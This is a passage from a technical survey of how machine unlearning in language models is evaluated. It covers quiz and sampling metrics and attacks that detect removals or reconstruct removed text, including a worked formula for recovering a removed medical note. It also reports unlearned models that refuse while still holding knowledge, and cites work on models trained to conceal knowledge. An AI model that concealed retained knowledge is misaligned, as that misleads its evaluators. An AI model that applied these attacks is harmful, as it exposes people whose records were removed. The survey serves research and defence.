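Suppose a forget text has 40 tokens. The original model needs the first 4 to reproduce the rest, so it scores 0.90. The retrained model needs the first 38 and scores 0.05, because it can complete only the last two tokens, which end a familiar phrase. A badly over-unlearned model scores 0.

Extraction Strength doesn't penalise scores below the reference. Comparing a model's score with the retrained model's helps only a little, because the retrained model already scores so close to zero that no model can score far below it. A score of zero is therefore consistent with both successful unlearning and a collapsed model.

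A low score also doesn't rule out extensive copying, because one wrong token is enough to break an exact match. If a model given the first 4 tokens reproduces everything except token 30, the tester has to supply the first 30 tokens, and the score is 0.25 instead of 0.90. ROUGE-L would still show nearly complete overlap.

### TOFU's Truth Ratio and forget-quality test

TOFU's *Truth Ratio* uses the probabilities that a model assigns to prepared answers, so it doesn't depend on what the model happens to write. For each question, the tester has a reworded version of the correct answer and several wrong answers in a similar form. Write *P* for the probability of an answer and *L* for its length in tokens. Then

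Truth Ratio = (average of *P*^(1/*L*) over the wrong answers) / (*P*^(1/*L*) for the reworded correct answer).

The power 1/*L* turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. Rewording the correct answer prevents a model from passing just because it has unlearned one exact phrasing. These made-up figures show how the ratio behaves:

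| Model | Correct answer, per token | Wrong answers, per token | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Over-unlearned | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Collapsed | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

The ratio rises with forgetting and has no upper limit, so treating higher ratios as better would reward over-unlearning. At a ratio of 10, the model assigns much lower probability to the true answer than to the false ones, which a model never trained on information about the author would not be expected to do.

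TOFU's *forget quality* avoids this mistake by comparing the unlearned model's Truth Ratios with the retrained model's. As Liu and colleagues explain, it is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and a high value means that the two sets of ratios have similar distributions. The test measures the largest gap between the two models in the share of questions whose ratios fall below the same cut-off. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A shift in either direction lowers the p-value, so forget quality penalises over-unlearning.

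However, a p-value measures the evidence for a difference, not its size. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so forgetting 1% of the 200 authors gives 40 questions and forgetting 10% gives 400. If the largest gap is 0.15 in both cases, the p-value is about 0.76 with 40 questions and 0.0002 with 400. The same departure from the retrained model therefore looks like excellent unlearning in the small test and a clear failure in the large one. A tester should report the gap as well as the p-value, and compare p-values only between tests of the same size.

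A collapsed model can also score well, because general damage lowers both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. In the example above, its ratio of 1.0 is close to the retrained model's 0.9. Liu and colleagues found that several older methods either had very low forget quality or improved it only by making the model much less useful.

### Four reasons for a low quiz score

Most tests of hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, and nobody has retrained the large models being tested, so testers use the chance level as the target. Liu and colleagues want accuracy near 25% on four-option questions, as do Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) in *Unlearners Can Lie*.

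The 25% target may be too low. Liu and colleagues removed economics from the model Zephyr-7B while trying to keep econometrics, the statistical branch of the subject. Accuracy on econometrics stayed at 47.4%, while accuracy on economics fell from 58.1% to 20.6%. A model that had never trained on economics texts but could still do econometrics would probably answer some economics questions correctly without guessing, so it should score above 25%.

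At least four behaviours can produce a low score:

- *Ignorance*: the model chooses an option without knowing which is right, and scores about 25%.
- *Refusal*: the model declines to answer.
- *Broken output*: the model writes gibberish.
- *Steering away*: the model avoids the right answer more often than a guesser would.

Only steering away from the right answer requires information about it. A model can't systematically avoid an option unless something in its parameters or in the question distinguishes that option from the others.

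The scoring method determines how refusal and broken output affect the result. Many testers compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and take the most probable letter as its answer. This forces a choice, so a broken model scores about 25%. If the tester reads the written answer instead, the same model scores about zero.

Reisizadeh and colleagues saw both results with NPO on WMDP's biology questions. The model chose the right letter 26% of the time, but its free-form answers were gibberish, and a second language model, used as a judge, detected no hazardous information in them.

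A refusal can also hide knowledge the model still has. Gu and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to answer "I don't know". The model refused 15.0% of open questions about hazardous biology, up from 5.9% before unlearning, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%.

They also trained a model to refuse after a different method had lowered its accuracy. It refused 63.4% of the open questions, but when they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, it kept to its refusal on only 26.2% of all the questions.

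### Is 20% really below chance?

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions. A model that guessed blindly would get 318 right on average, and its accuracy would have a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

An accuracy of 20% means about 255 right answers, which is 4.1 standard errors below chance. Guessing would produce a score that low roughly once in 50,000 tests. Liu and colleagues report 23.2% on these questions for the model DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which is 1.5 standard errors below chance and needs no special explanation. They also report 20.6% on economics, which would be 1.4 standard errors below chance if the test had 200 questions and 2.5 if it had 600. They applied their method to 100 models, and with that many results, a few should be at least two standard errors below chance by luck.

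Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a score of 20% on 1,273 questions, but the model may not be steering away from the right answers either. The calculation assumes that the model always gives a readable answer and that its choices are unrelated to anything that distinguishes right options from wrong ones. Those assumptions can fail for several harmless reasons.

Unreadable answers can pull a score below chance. If an ignorant model gives no recognisable letter on a fifth of the questions, and the tester marks those as wrong, the model will score 25% on the rest and 20% overall. The tester should count these answers separately.

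A model that favours one letter can score below chance if that letter is correct less often than the others. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of the forget set, on a small model called Gemma. Gemma then answered "A" on 62% of questions, up from 25%. This preference doesn't matter if each letter is correct equally often. But if "A" were correct on only 15% of the questions, and the model chose the other letters equally often and at random, it would score 20%.

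A tester can remove this effect by asking each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. Each option then appears in each position six times, so a model that always answers "A" gets exactly 6 of 24 right.

Clues in the wording can push a score below chance. Suppose the right option is the shortest on only 20% of the questions. A model that always chose the shortest option would score 20%, whatever order the options were in. A tester can check for this by calculating the scores for always choosing the shortest option and always choosing the longest, then repeating the test on questions whose options are of similar length.

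Farrell and colleagues show that testing a question with its answer options in only one order can mislead. They forced one of the model's internal features, related to evolution and adaptation, to a large negative value. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model went from giving the right option a probability above 99% to giving one wrong option a probability above 99%. Across all 24 orders of the options, the model still got 5 right, close to the 6 expected from guessing, so the result from one order could be mistaken for confident steering away from the right answer.

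They note that a model whose knowledge is gone should guess, while one that has swapped the right answer for a wrong one should choose the same wrong option however the options are ordered. A consistent choice on a single question doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because a model that doesn't know it may prefer one option's wording. Steering away from the right answer shows up as a tendency to avoid it across many questions, even after the tester has ruled out the harmless causes.

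A more sensitive test is to check how often the model ranks the right answer as its *least* likely option, which would be 25% for an ignorant model. Suppose a model ranks the right answer last on a fifth of the questions and guesses on the rest. It scores only 20%, but an observer who always picks the option the model ranks last scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%, which is the quiz equivalent of reversing the rule in a membership attack.

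### Adding an "I don't know" option

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to distinguish ignorance from avoidance by adding "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions. They took each model's choice to be the option whose full text it gave the highest probability.

| Model | One of the four original options | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
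| RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| NPO | 5.9% | 94.2% |

They read NPO's result as a sign of over-forgetting, because the model avoids all four original options. A control experiment by Gu and colleagues makes it doubtful that the model also recognises its own ignorance.

Option E was first "I don't know" and then an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". Models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods, including NPO, chose the irrelevant sentence about as often as "I don't know". A second model, unlearned with NPO, chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 71.1%.

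They then moved the extra option to a random position. The NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It had apparently favoured the last position regardless of what the option said. The model was also badly damaged. It answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 for the original model.

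The control doesn't fully explain the 94.2%, because Gu and colleagues asked the models to reply with a letter, while Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the text of the options. A preference for the last letter shouldn't affect the text comparison, but another bias might. The four original options often contain technical terms, while "Sorry, I don't know the answer" is everyday English. A model that has learned to give biological vocabulary a very low probability could select the everyday sentence regardless of its meaning. Offering the sentence about California and scoring it with Reisizadeh and colleagues' method would test this.

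### Sampling many answers with leak@k

Most extraction and quiz tests take one answer per question, built by choosing the most probable token at each step. Deployed models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a user who asks the same question several times can get different answers. A fact missing from the test's answer may still appear in one of these.

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed *leak@k* to measure this. The tester draws *k* answers to the same question, scores each for how much it reveals and keeps the highest score. leak@k is the expected value of that maximum. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability *p*, then

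leak@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers. To estimate leak@k reliably, Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and averaged over every possible group of *k* answers.

An example from the news articles shows how sampling can reveal a hidden answer. The question was what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland, and the answer is £45.50. After an unlearned model produced the pound sign, it gave the next character, "4", an average probability of only 0.18. Once it had sampled the "4", the probabilities of later characters rose as high as 0.86. Always choosing the most likely token would probably have missed the price at the first digit.

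Averaging over many samples can miss the effect too. On TOFU, the NPO model's most likely answer revealed the fact for 19.0% of questions, and 20.5% of its random samples did. The totals are similar because two opposite changes nearly cancel. Sampling raised the rate from 0% to 10.7% on questions where the most likely answer had not revealed the fact, and lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on the rest.

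The next table shows leak@k on TOFU with unrestricted sampling. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one, which avoids ROUGE-L's problem with shared words. GradDiff is gradient ascent with retain-set training, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, combined here with GradDiff.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
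|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Leak@k rises steeply with the number of samples even for the retrained model, which gives the correct answer at least once in 128 samples on 62% of the questions. That model never trained on these authors, so its correct answers must be guesses. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from the steep rise in leak@k that nearly all existing methods leave the knowledge in place, but the increase from 0.206 to 0.745 for NPO's model doesn't show that it retained any. The evidence that it did is the gap between it and the retrained model, which grows from 0.037 with one sample to 0.123 with 128.

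The news articles provide similar examples. One question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model's most likely answer was nonsense, but one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669. The model also produced the number of jobs that Vodafone planned to cut, perhaps because another article in the retain set mentioned it.

Guessing matters even more on a multiple-choice quiz. A model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight samples, and a 99% chance in sixteen.

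RULE scores 0.041, far below the retrained model's 0.622. Reisizadeh and colleagues present this as almost no leakage, but RULE suppresses correct guesses as well as memories. It repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds those that match the truth to the forget set and trains the model against them, whether the model remembered or guessed them.

Suppose a question asks for an author's genre and only twelve genres are plausible. If a model names eleven of them over 128 samples but never the twelfth, the omission suggests that the twelfth is the answer. It is unknown whether RULE's models do this, but a tester could check by looking for plausible answers that the retrained model often gives and the unlearned model never does.

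### Is a score below the reference a failure?

The disagreement over these scores is partly about what unlearning is for. Qiu and colleagues set a looser goal, which doesn't refer to a retrained model. Under that goal, no score is too low as long as the model keeps everything else.

The case for the lowest possible score is strongest for hazardous knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that even one leaked answer can be catastrophic, so a developer should aim for no leak even in the worst of many samples. The retrained model would fail that standard because it sometimes guesses correctly. And if a developer has announced that it removed information about biological weapons, an odd score on that subject reveals little about any individual. A publisher that objects only to copying could also argue that less overlap is always better.

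People who want an unlearned model to match the retrained model are usually trying to protect privacy, since an unusual score can reveal that data was removed. Liu and colleagues apply the same standard more widely. They don't count fixed refusals as unlearning, because a model that never trained on the data would be very unlikely to give them. They also judge the removal of copyrighted text by how far the unlearned model is from one that never trained on that text.

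Matching the retrained model's score also makes practical sense when privacy isn't at stake. Its 20.8 on the news articles comes largely from grammar, common words and sensible inference from the opening lines. A method has to destroy some of those abilities to reach zero, and the two methods that reached zero in MUSE could no longer answer any questions about the retain set.

Gu and colleagues propose a third standard, under which the model should answer "I don't know" every time it is asked. They consider an invented answer worse because it misleads the user. A retrained model that guesses confidently would fail this standard, while a privacy tester would treat consistent refusals as a departure from the retrained model.

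Individual papers also mix these standards. Liu and colleagues set 25% as the target quiz score but describe unlearning that produced a score of 20.6% on economics as perfect. Reisizadeh and colleagues call NPO's gibberish a sign of over-forgetting but elsewhere present the same outputs as evidence that NPO is a robust unlearning method.

Testers therefore need to know why the material was removed before they can interpret a low score. If the purpose is privacy, any clear departure from the retrained model counts against the method. If the purpose is to remove hazardous knowledge, a safety team may accept refusals or broken output on that subject, provided that the model no longer holds the knowledge and still works on other subjects. The team shouldn't accept steering away from the right answer, because if the model reliably assigns the right answer the lowest probability, someone looking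 for dangerous information can find it by choosing the lowest-ranked option.

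## Testing whether the removal itself can be detected

The tests so far start from records the tester already has. An outside observer may know much less and want to find out whether a developer edited the model, which records it removed, or what those records said. Detecting the edit does little harm if the developer has already announced that it removed hazardous knowledge. Identifying one patient's record as removed is more harmful because it reveals that the record was in the training data, and recovering the diagnosis is worse still.

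An observer's access to the model affects what they can learn. A customer of a chat service usually sees only text, while some programming interfaces also return token probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also calculate its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and its gradients. Someone who saved an earlier version of the model, or its outputs, can compare the model before and after the removal. Some attacks also require prior knowledge, such as a list of candidate records or the opening words of a removed text.

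### Was this model edited?

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to an original model and an unlearned one, then trained a small neural network to tell which model had produced each response. The network's input is either the text alone or the activations from just before the model calculates its token probabilities. Access to those activations normally requires the weights.

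Papernotes' online summary of the paper, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, lists four models: Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. Chen and colleagues used RMU and NPO to unlearn hazardous knowledge from each. They tested the classifier on WMDP questions, which concern the removed topic, and on two unrelated sources, MMLU (broad exam questions) and UltraChat (ordinary conversations).

NPO was easy to detect. From text alone, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time for Zephyr-7B, even on unrelated prompts. RMU was harder, as these text-only accuracies show:

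| Model | Classifier's training prompts | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | WMDP and MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |

The last row is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that has seen only answers about the removed topic apparently learns what is odd about those answers, which doesn't help with other subjects. Even mixed training failed for Zephyr-7B, which scores 53.7% in Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a leaderboard of published results.

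Detection from activations was generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated prompts for RMU too. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning shifts the activations along a few main directions. For RMU, the shift sometimes appears only in the earlier layers that the method edits and not in the final one, which helps explain why RMU is so hard to detect from the text.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Yi-34B does stand out, but the four models come from different families, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 76.9% on MMLU, slightly less than the smaller Llama model. Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

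These accuracies are for a single response, but an observer can ask many questions. If the classifier is right 79% of the time for both kinds of model and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 responses is right about 98% of the time. Errors on similar prompts are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, a model might be detectable over a thousand responses even if accuracy on a single response is near 54%.

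The attack also requires labelled responses from known original and unlearned models. An observer who can't obtain them for the model being tested has to train the classifier on another model. According to Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)*, the best activation classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.6% accurate, but those trained on other models were only 75% to 82% accurate on it. Classifiers trained on Llama-3.1-8B transferred poorly to the other models.

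### Would ordinary fine-tuning look the same?

Because every response in the experiment came from either the original model or an unlearned one, the classifier could succeed by detecting any change to the original. Developers often change models for other reasons, such as teaching them a company's style or improving the code they write. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic also leaves traces, so the classifier might well flag an ordinary fine-tuned model.

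Another possible explanation is that the classifier is detecting damage. *Seamless Deception* (2026), which studies models trained to conceal knowledge, raises this possibility because unlearning can make a model less fluent and less capable. Its experiments suggest that detection doesn't require damage, since classifiers still identified one method of hiding knowledge behind a password that left performance and fluency intact. But those experiments tested concealment rather than unlearning, so the near-perfect results for NPO could still come mostly from damage.

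To settle this, a tester would need several kinds of control model, all made from the same original:

- *Harmless fine-tuning:* train on ordinary text, with the same number of steps and about the same total change to the parameters.
- *Matched damage:* fine-tune badly until the model loses as much general ability as the unlearned one.
- *Sham removal:* run the unlearning method on comparable texts that the model never trained on.
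- *Retraining:* where possible, train without the forget set.

The tester should train the classifier on some fine-tuning data sets and unlearning methods, and test it on others. If the classifier also flags harmless fine-tuning, it detects editing in general. If it flags the sham removal but neither kind of fine-tuned model, it detects the use of an unlearning method. That doesn't show that the targeted texts were ever in the training data. The retrained model matters because any successful removal makes a model differ from the original, so only a difference from the retrained model is a fault in the removal.

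As with single records, most flags are false alarms if removals are rare. If 1% of public models have gone through unlearning, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the others, only about 8% of its flags are correct.

### Which records did the developer remove?

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker already knows a removal took place. Its framework, FUMA, gives the attacker an unlearned model and a list of questions, exactly one of which the developer targeted. The attack scores each question and ranks the list. The main measure, recall@1, is the share of models for which the targeted question ranks first.

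They unlearned single question-and-answer pairs from Llama-2-7B. Some pairs came from TOFU and others from RWKU, a set of questions about real public figures who appeared in the model's pretraining data. The main experiments used GradDiff, the combination of gradient ascent and retain-set training. They applied it through LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains small added matrices called adapters.

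The table gives recall@1 with five candidates. In the easy version the candidates come from all topics, and in the hard version they are all about the same person.

| Attack | Access | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | text | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Highest loss on the question | probabilities | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Largest gradient | weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
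| Ratio of adapter gradient to other gradients | weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A gradient measures how much the loss would change with small changes in the parameters. Deepak and colleagues suggest that repeated gradient ascent on one question leaves a small, steep bump in the loss there. The bump is hard to recognise by its height, because some questions have a high loss anyway, but its steepness is unusual. Dividing the adapter gradient by the gradient elsewhere also cancels some of the differences between questions.

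The ratio attack still had a recall@1 of 98% with 1,000 candidates. It also worked without a short list of candidates. On 30 models that had unlearned RWKU questions, the attack first ranked the 200 people, then ranked all the questions about the top three. For 27 of the 30 models, it ranked the right question first out of 2,878 possibilities.

The loss attack was no better than chance at every number of candidates tested. Its recall fell from 22% with five candidates to zero with 50, which Deepak and colleagues describe as a sharp drop, but random guessing also falls from 20% to 2%. The 14.8% in the hard version is consistent with chance too, since with 101 models it is only 1.3 standard errors below 20%.

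This failure is only weak evidence that an attacker with the complete record would also fail. FUMA's attacker has only the question, while the removal acts mainly on the answer. The attack also compares raw losses across different questions, whereas U-LiRA uses a separate reference for each record.

The 99% result has limits too. The developer made 600 passes over a single pair, far more than in a typical removal, and the attacker must know which parameters belong to the adapter to compute the ratio. A developer can merge the adapter into the main weights before release, which hides that boundary unless the attacker has the original weights to subtract. When the attack used only gradients outside the adapter, recall@1 was 32.7%, still clearly above chance. Deepak and colleagues argue that the attack should carry over to full fine-tuning because the size of the adapter made no difference,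 but every adapter they tested was separate from the other weights.

This signature doesn't depend on over-unlearning. In a test on eight models, the ratio attack ranked the right question first at every checkpoint, starting at the hundredth pass. Yet before 600 passes, models often still gave the original answer. One correctly named Brussels as an author's birthplace until the seventh checkpoint, when it switched to Montreal. An observer could therefore detect the removal before it had worked.

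### Identifying removals from text

The near-random result for GPT-4 applies to a method that leaves plausible answers, and refusals are easier to notice. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) reconstructed removed questions from text answers alone, without the original model or a list containing those questions (*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*).

The attacker starts with questions that the developer kept. It collects the names in them and replaces each name with a blank to make templates, such as "Where was ___ born?" It then searches broadly for unusual refusals by trying names in templates, and uses most of its queries on the combinations that look most promising. Refusals can spread to other questions about the same person, so the attacker finally asks the model the same set of questions about each leading candidate and compares the refusal rates.

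Au and colleagues tested the attack on three unlearning methods, three language models and three sets of questions. It identified the people or companies involved with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the removed questions, using up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination. The attack relies on each name also appearing in the questions the developer kept, so a person whose records were all removed would be harder to find.

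The question can be sensitive even when the answer stays hidden. If a medical assistant discusses a patient freely but refuses when asked about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests a connection between the patient and HIV. Au and colleagues found that the usual scores on the forget set did not predict how easily an attacker could discover the removed questions. A model can have a low extraction rate because it gives the same refusal to every removed question, which lets an attacker identify them.

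An observer who can see a model's output probabilities can look for over-unlearning directly. Chen and colleagues identified forget-set questions with over 70% accuracy from simple statistics of the model's outputs, such as how evenly it spreads its probability. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses over-unlearning to mark ownership of a model. The owner chooses questions that the model answers confidently, unlearns the answers and keeps the list secret. If a suspect model later gives those answers unusually low probabilities, the owner concludes that somebody copied the marked model, because an unmarked model would be unlikely to give them such low probabilities.

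### Comparing the model before and after

"When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy" (Min Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that removing a record from a model can expose that record more than the original model did. The attacker queries the model from before the removal and the one from after it with the same record, then trains a classifier on the two sets of outputs. The record's score before removal serves as the baseline for its score afterward.

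Consider three forget texts and three holdout texts, with these losses:

| Text | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget A | 0.9 | 2.1 | +1.2 |
| Forget B | 1.3 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Forget C | 2.3 | 2.9 | +0.6 |
| Holdout D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Holdout E | 2.4 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| Holdout F | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

On the original model, the attack AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. On the later model it is exactly 0.5, because four and a half of the nine pairs are in the expected order, counting each tie as half. The later model's losses could come from a retrained model. But the loss changed more on every forget text than on any holdout text, so an attacker who ranks the texts by that change separates the two groups perfectly. A model can therefore match the reference AUC even when an attacker who compares it with the original can tell which texts were removed.

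Later work found the same advantage in language models. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* reports that, on GPT-Neo-1.3B, attacks using both versions beat ordinary attacks on the original alone. Min Chen and colleagues' attack worked better with the model's full probabilities than with only its final choice. In FUMA, ranking questions by the change in loss raised recall@1 from 19.8% to 49.3%, more than the plain gradient attack achieved with access to the weights.

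The earlier version is sometimes public from the start. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) considers a publisher that erases concepts from an open image generator and releases the edited weights. The attack searches for the weight changes and identifies the erased concepts from a vocabulary of ordinary words, without generating any images. A company that downloads an open language model and makes it unlearn something is in the same position, because anyone can download the original too.

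A developer may want the removal to be detectable. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue that people who ask for a removal should get evidence that it took place. For each response, they subtract the unlearned model's log-probability from the original model's and average over the tokens. They then calculate an AUC that measures how well this gap separates forget examples from retain examples.

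With 10% of the TOFU authors removed from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the audit AUC was above 0.99 for eight of eleven methods. Plain gradient ascent had an AUC of only 0.62, probably because it had also damaged the model's predictions for the retain set. With 5% removed, NPO and SimNPO had the best possible score on a test of what an outsider could detect from the later model's answers. Their audit AUC was still 1.000, so someone with both versions of the model could detect the removal perfectly.

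Tiwary and colleagues apply their rule about direction inconsistently. For the outsider's attack, they report the distance from 0.5, so the direction doesn't matter. For the developer's audit, they treat GradDiff's AUC of 0.0 with entropy as the statistic as a failure, even though reversing the test's direction would make it 1, a perfect audit.

The audit proves that the model changed more on the forget set than elsewhere, but not that the information is gone. Tiwary and colleagues also propose widening the gap by further training, then hiding it from customers with a filter that generates answers from the original model and rejects those with a large gap. The developer would have to keep running the original model, which still contains the data. Outsiders also retain some advantage, since the AUC with the filter was still 0.11 to 0.15 away from 0.5. That is no improvement for the two methods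 that started about 0.10 away. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method for open-weight models, because the engineered gap could help an attacker recover the removed data.

### Recovering what the records said

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that recovers removed text from a model's weights before and after unlearning, without a list of candidates or an opening phrase. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Unlearning a text changes the embeddings of its tokens, so the attacker compares the two versions to get a short list of words the text may have contained.

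The attack then builds sentences one token at a time and keeps those that score highest. It uses perplexity, which is low for text that a model finds predictable. If *O* is a candidate's perplexity under the original model and *U* its perplexity under the unlearned one, the score is

(*U* − *O*) / *O*^*A*,

where the exponent *A* grows with the length of the candidate. Take *A* = 2. A removed sentence with *O* = 2 and *U* = 16 scores 3.5. An ordinary sentence with perplexities of 10 and 10.5 scores 0.005, and a jumble of words with 500 and 900 scores 0.0016. The numerator favours text that became harder to predict, and the denominator excludes nonsense.

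When NPO removed eight news texts from Llama-2 7B, *TRACE* recovered an average of 95% of them exactly over ten trials. The same search using only the original model's perplexity recovered 37.5%. With 128 texts removed at once, the attack recovered 74%. Compressing the unlearned model to four bits per parameter did not change the exact matches.

Without the weights, the attacker has to search the whole vocabulary. On a smaller model, TinyLlama, the share of exact matches fell from 76% with the weights to 55% with token probabilities alone. Fine-tuning the model after the removal also weakened the attack, because it changed more embeddings, which lengthened the list of possible words. Retraining without the forget set weakened the attack much more, although it could still rebuild a small fraction of the texts exactly.

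Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attacked exact retraining directly. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference under the title *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. Their attacker knows the beginning of a removed text and has token probabilities from both versions. At each step, the attack exaggerates the difference between them:

log *q* = log *p*ₐ + *w*(log *p*ᵦ − log *p*ₐ).

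Here *p*ᵦ is the original model's probability for a possible next token, *p*ₐ is the retrained model's, and *q* is the score the attack uses to choose the next token. With *w* = 1, the formula returns the original model's probabilities, and a larger *w* moves the scores past them, farther from the retrained model's probabilities.

Suppose a removed medical note continues with "lupus". The original model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "lupus" 0.30, so it would write "asthma". The retrained model gives "asthma" 0.40 and "lupus" 0.05. With *w* = 2, *q* equals *p*ᵦ²/*p*ₐ, which is 0.4 for "asthma" and 1.8 for "lupus". The attack picks "lupus" because training on the note made that word more likely. A filter excludes tokens with extremely low probability under the original model, so that a tiny difference between two negligible probabilities can't produce nonsense.

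The table shows how often each approach completed a removed text exactly. In most tests the attacker knew the first half of each passage. For TOFU the attacker knew the question, and for the medical notes only details such as the patient's name and date of birth.

| Removed text | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News, Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
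| TOFU answers, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Synthetic medical notes | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

An attacker can recover almost nothing from the retrained model alone, as intended. The original model alone yields a good deal, and using both yields more. The improvement was smaller when the original had memorised the texts more thoroughly, because it could then complete many of them without the retrained model. Wu and colleagues chose *w* by testing several values on these data. A real attacker would have to guess it and might do somewhat worse.

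They found smaller gains with approximate methods. On TOFU, access to both versions raised exact completions from 7.0% to 12.0% after retraining, but only to 7.3% after gradient ascent and 8.0% after NPO. They attribute this to the damage approximate methods do to the model, which makes the later version a poor guide. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they used *w* = 1.2 for the approximate methods instead of 2.0, their usual setting for this model.

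*TRACE* finds the opposite ranking, with retraining much safer than the approximate methods, because the two attacks use different clues. The attack in *TRACE* works better when an update acts directly on the removed text, changing its tokens' embeddings and raising its perplexity, whereas retraining spreads small changes over the whole model. Wu and colleagues' attack needs a later model that works normally and differs from the original only in what it learned from the removed text, which is what retraining produces.

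### Which signatures an AUC can miss

An ordinary attack AUC, measured on the later model, detects only some of these signatures.

| Signature | Access needed | Relation to the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually low probability for removed answers | Probabilities and candidates | Coincides with over-unlearning, so the AUC should fall below its reference |
| Odd style on unrelated prompts | Text, plus labelled responses from similar models | Often reflects general damage, which can leave the AUC near 0.5 |
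| Unusual refusals | Text and retained questions | Can occur at any AUC, because the AUC doesn't measure what the model writes |
| Steep gradients at removed questions | Weights, preferably with a separate adapter | Can appear while the model still remembers the answer and the AUC is high |
| Large change in loss | Probabilities from both versions | Appears even if the AUC matches its reference |
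| Changed embeddings | Weights of both versions | Depends on how the developer updated the model, not on where the AUC ended |
| Text recovered after retraining | Probabilities from both versions and part of the text | The AUC equals its reference by definition |

Stopping an unlearning method at the right point can therefore remove the first signature but leave the others. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* found that a version of U-LiRA could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence, and drew similarly pessimistic conclusions about approximate methods.

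### A fault of the removal or of the release?

A model retrained without the removed records contains nothing learned from them. If it is the only version available, an observer can learn no more about a removed patient than the retain set reveals.

That protection fails when the original model is also available, because the original has still memorized the record. The retrained model then serves as a perfectly matched reference, like one of the shadow models that a likelihood-ratio attacker would otherwise have to train. No removal method can prevent this completely. If the original model has memorized a record and the new one hasn't, their outputs on that record must differ, and hiding the difference would mean leaving the memorized information in place.

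Exact retraining removed the data as it should, so the fault lies in the release, which left two versions of the model within reach of the same person. A developer who honours a removal request while the old version is still in circulation may leave the person who made it worse off. In the medical test, the attacker could have completed 14% of the patients' notes if the developer had never removed them, but could complete 21% after the removal.

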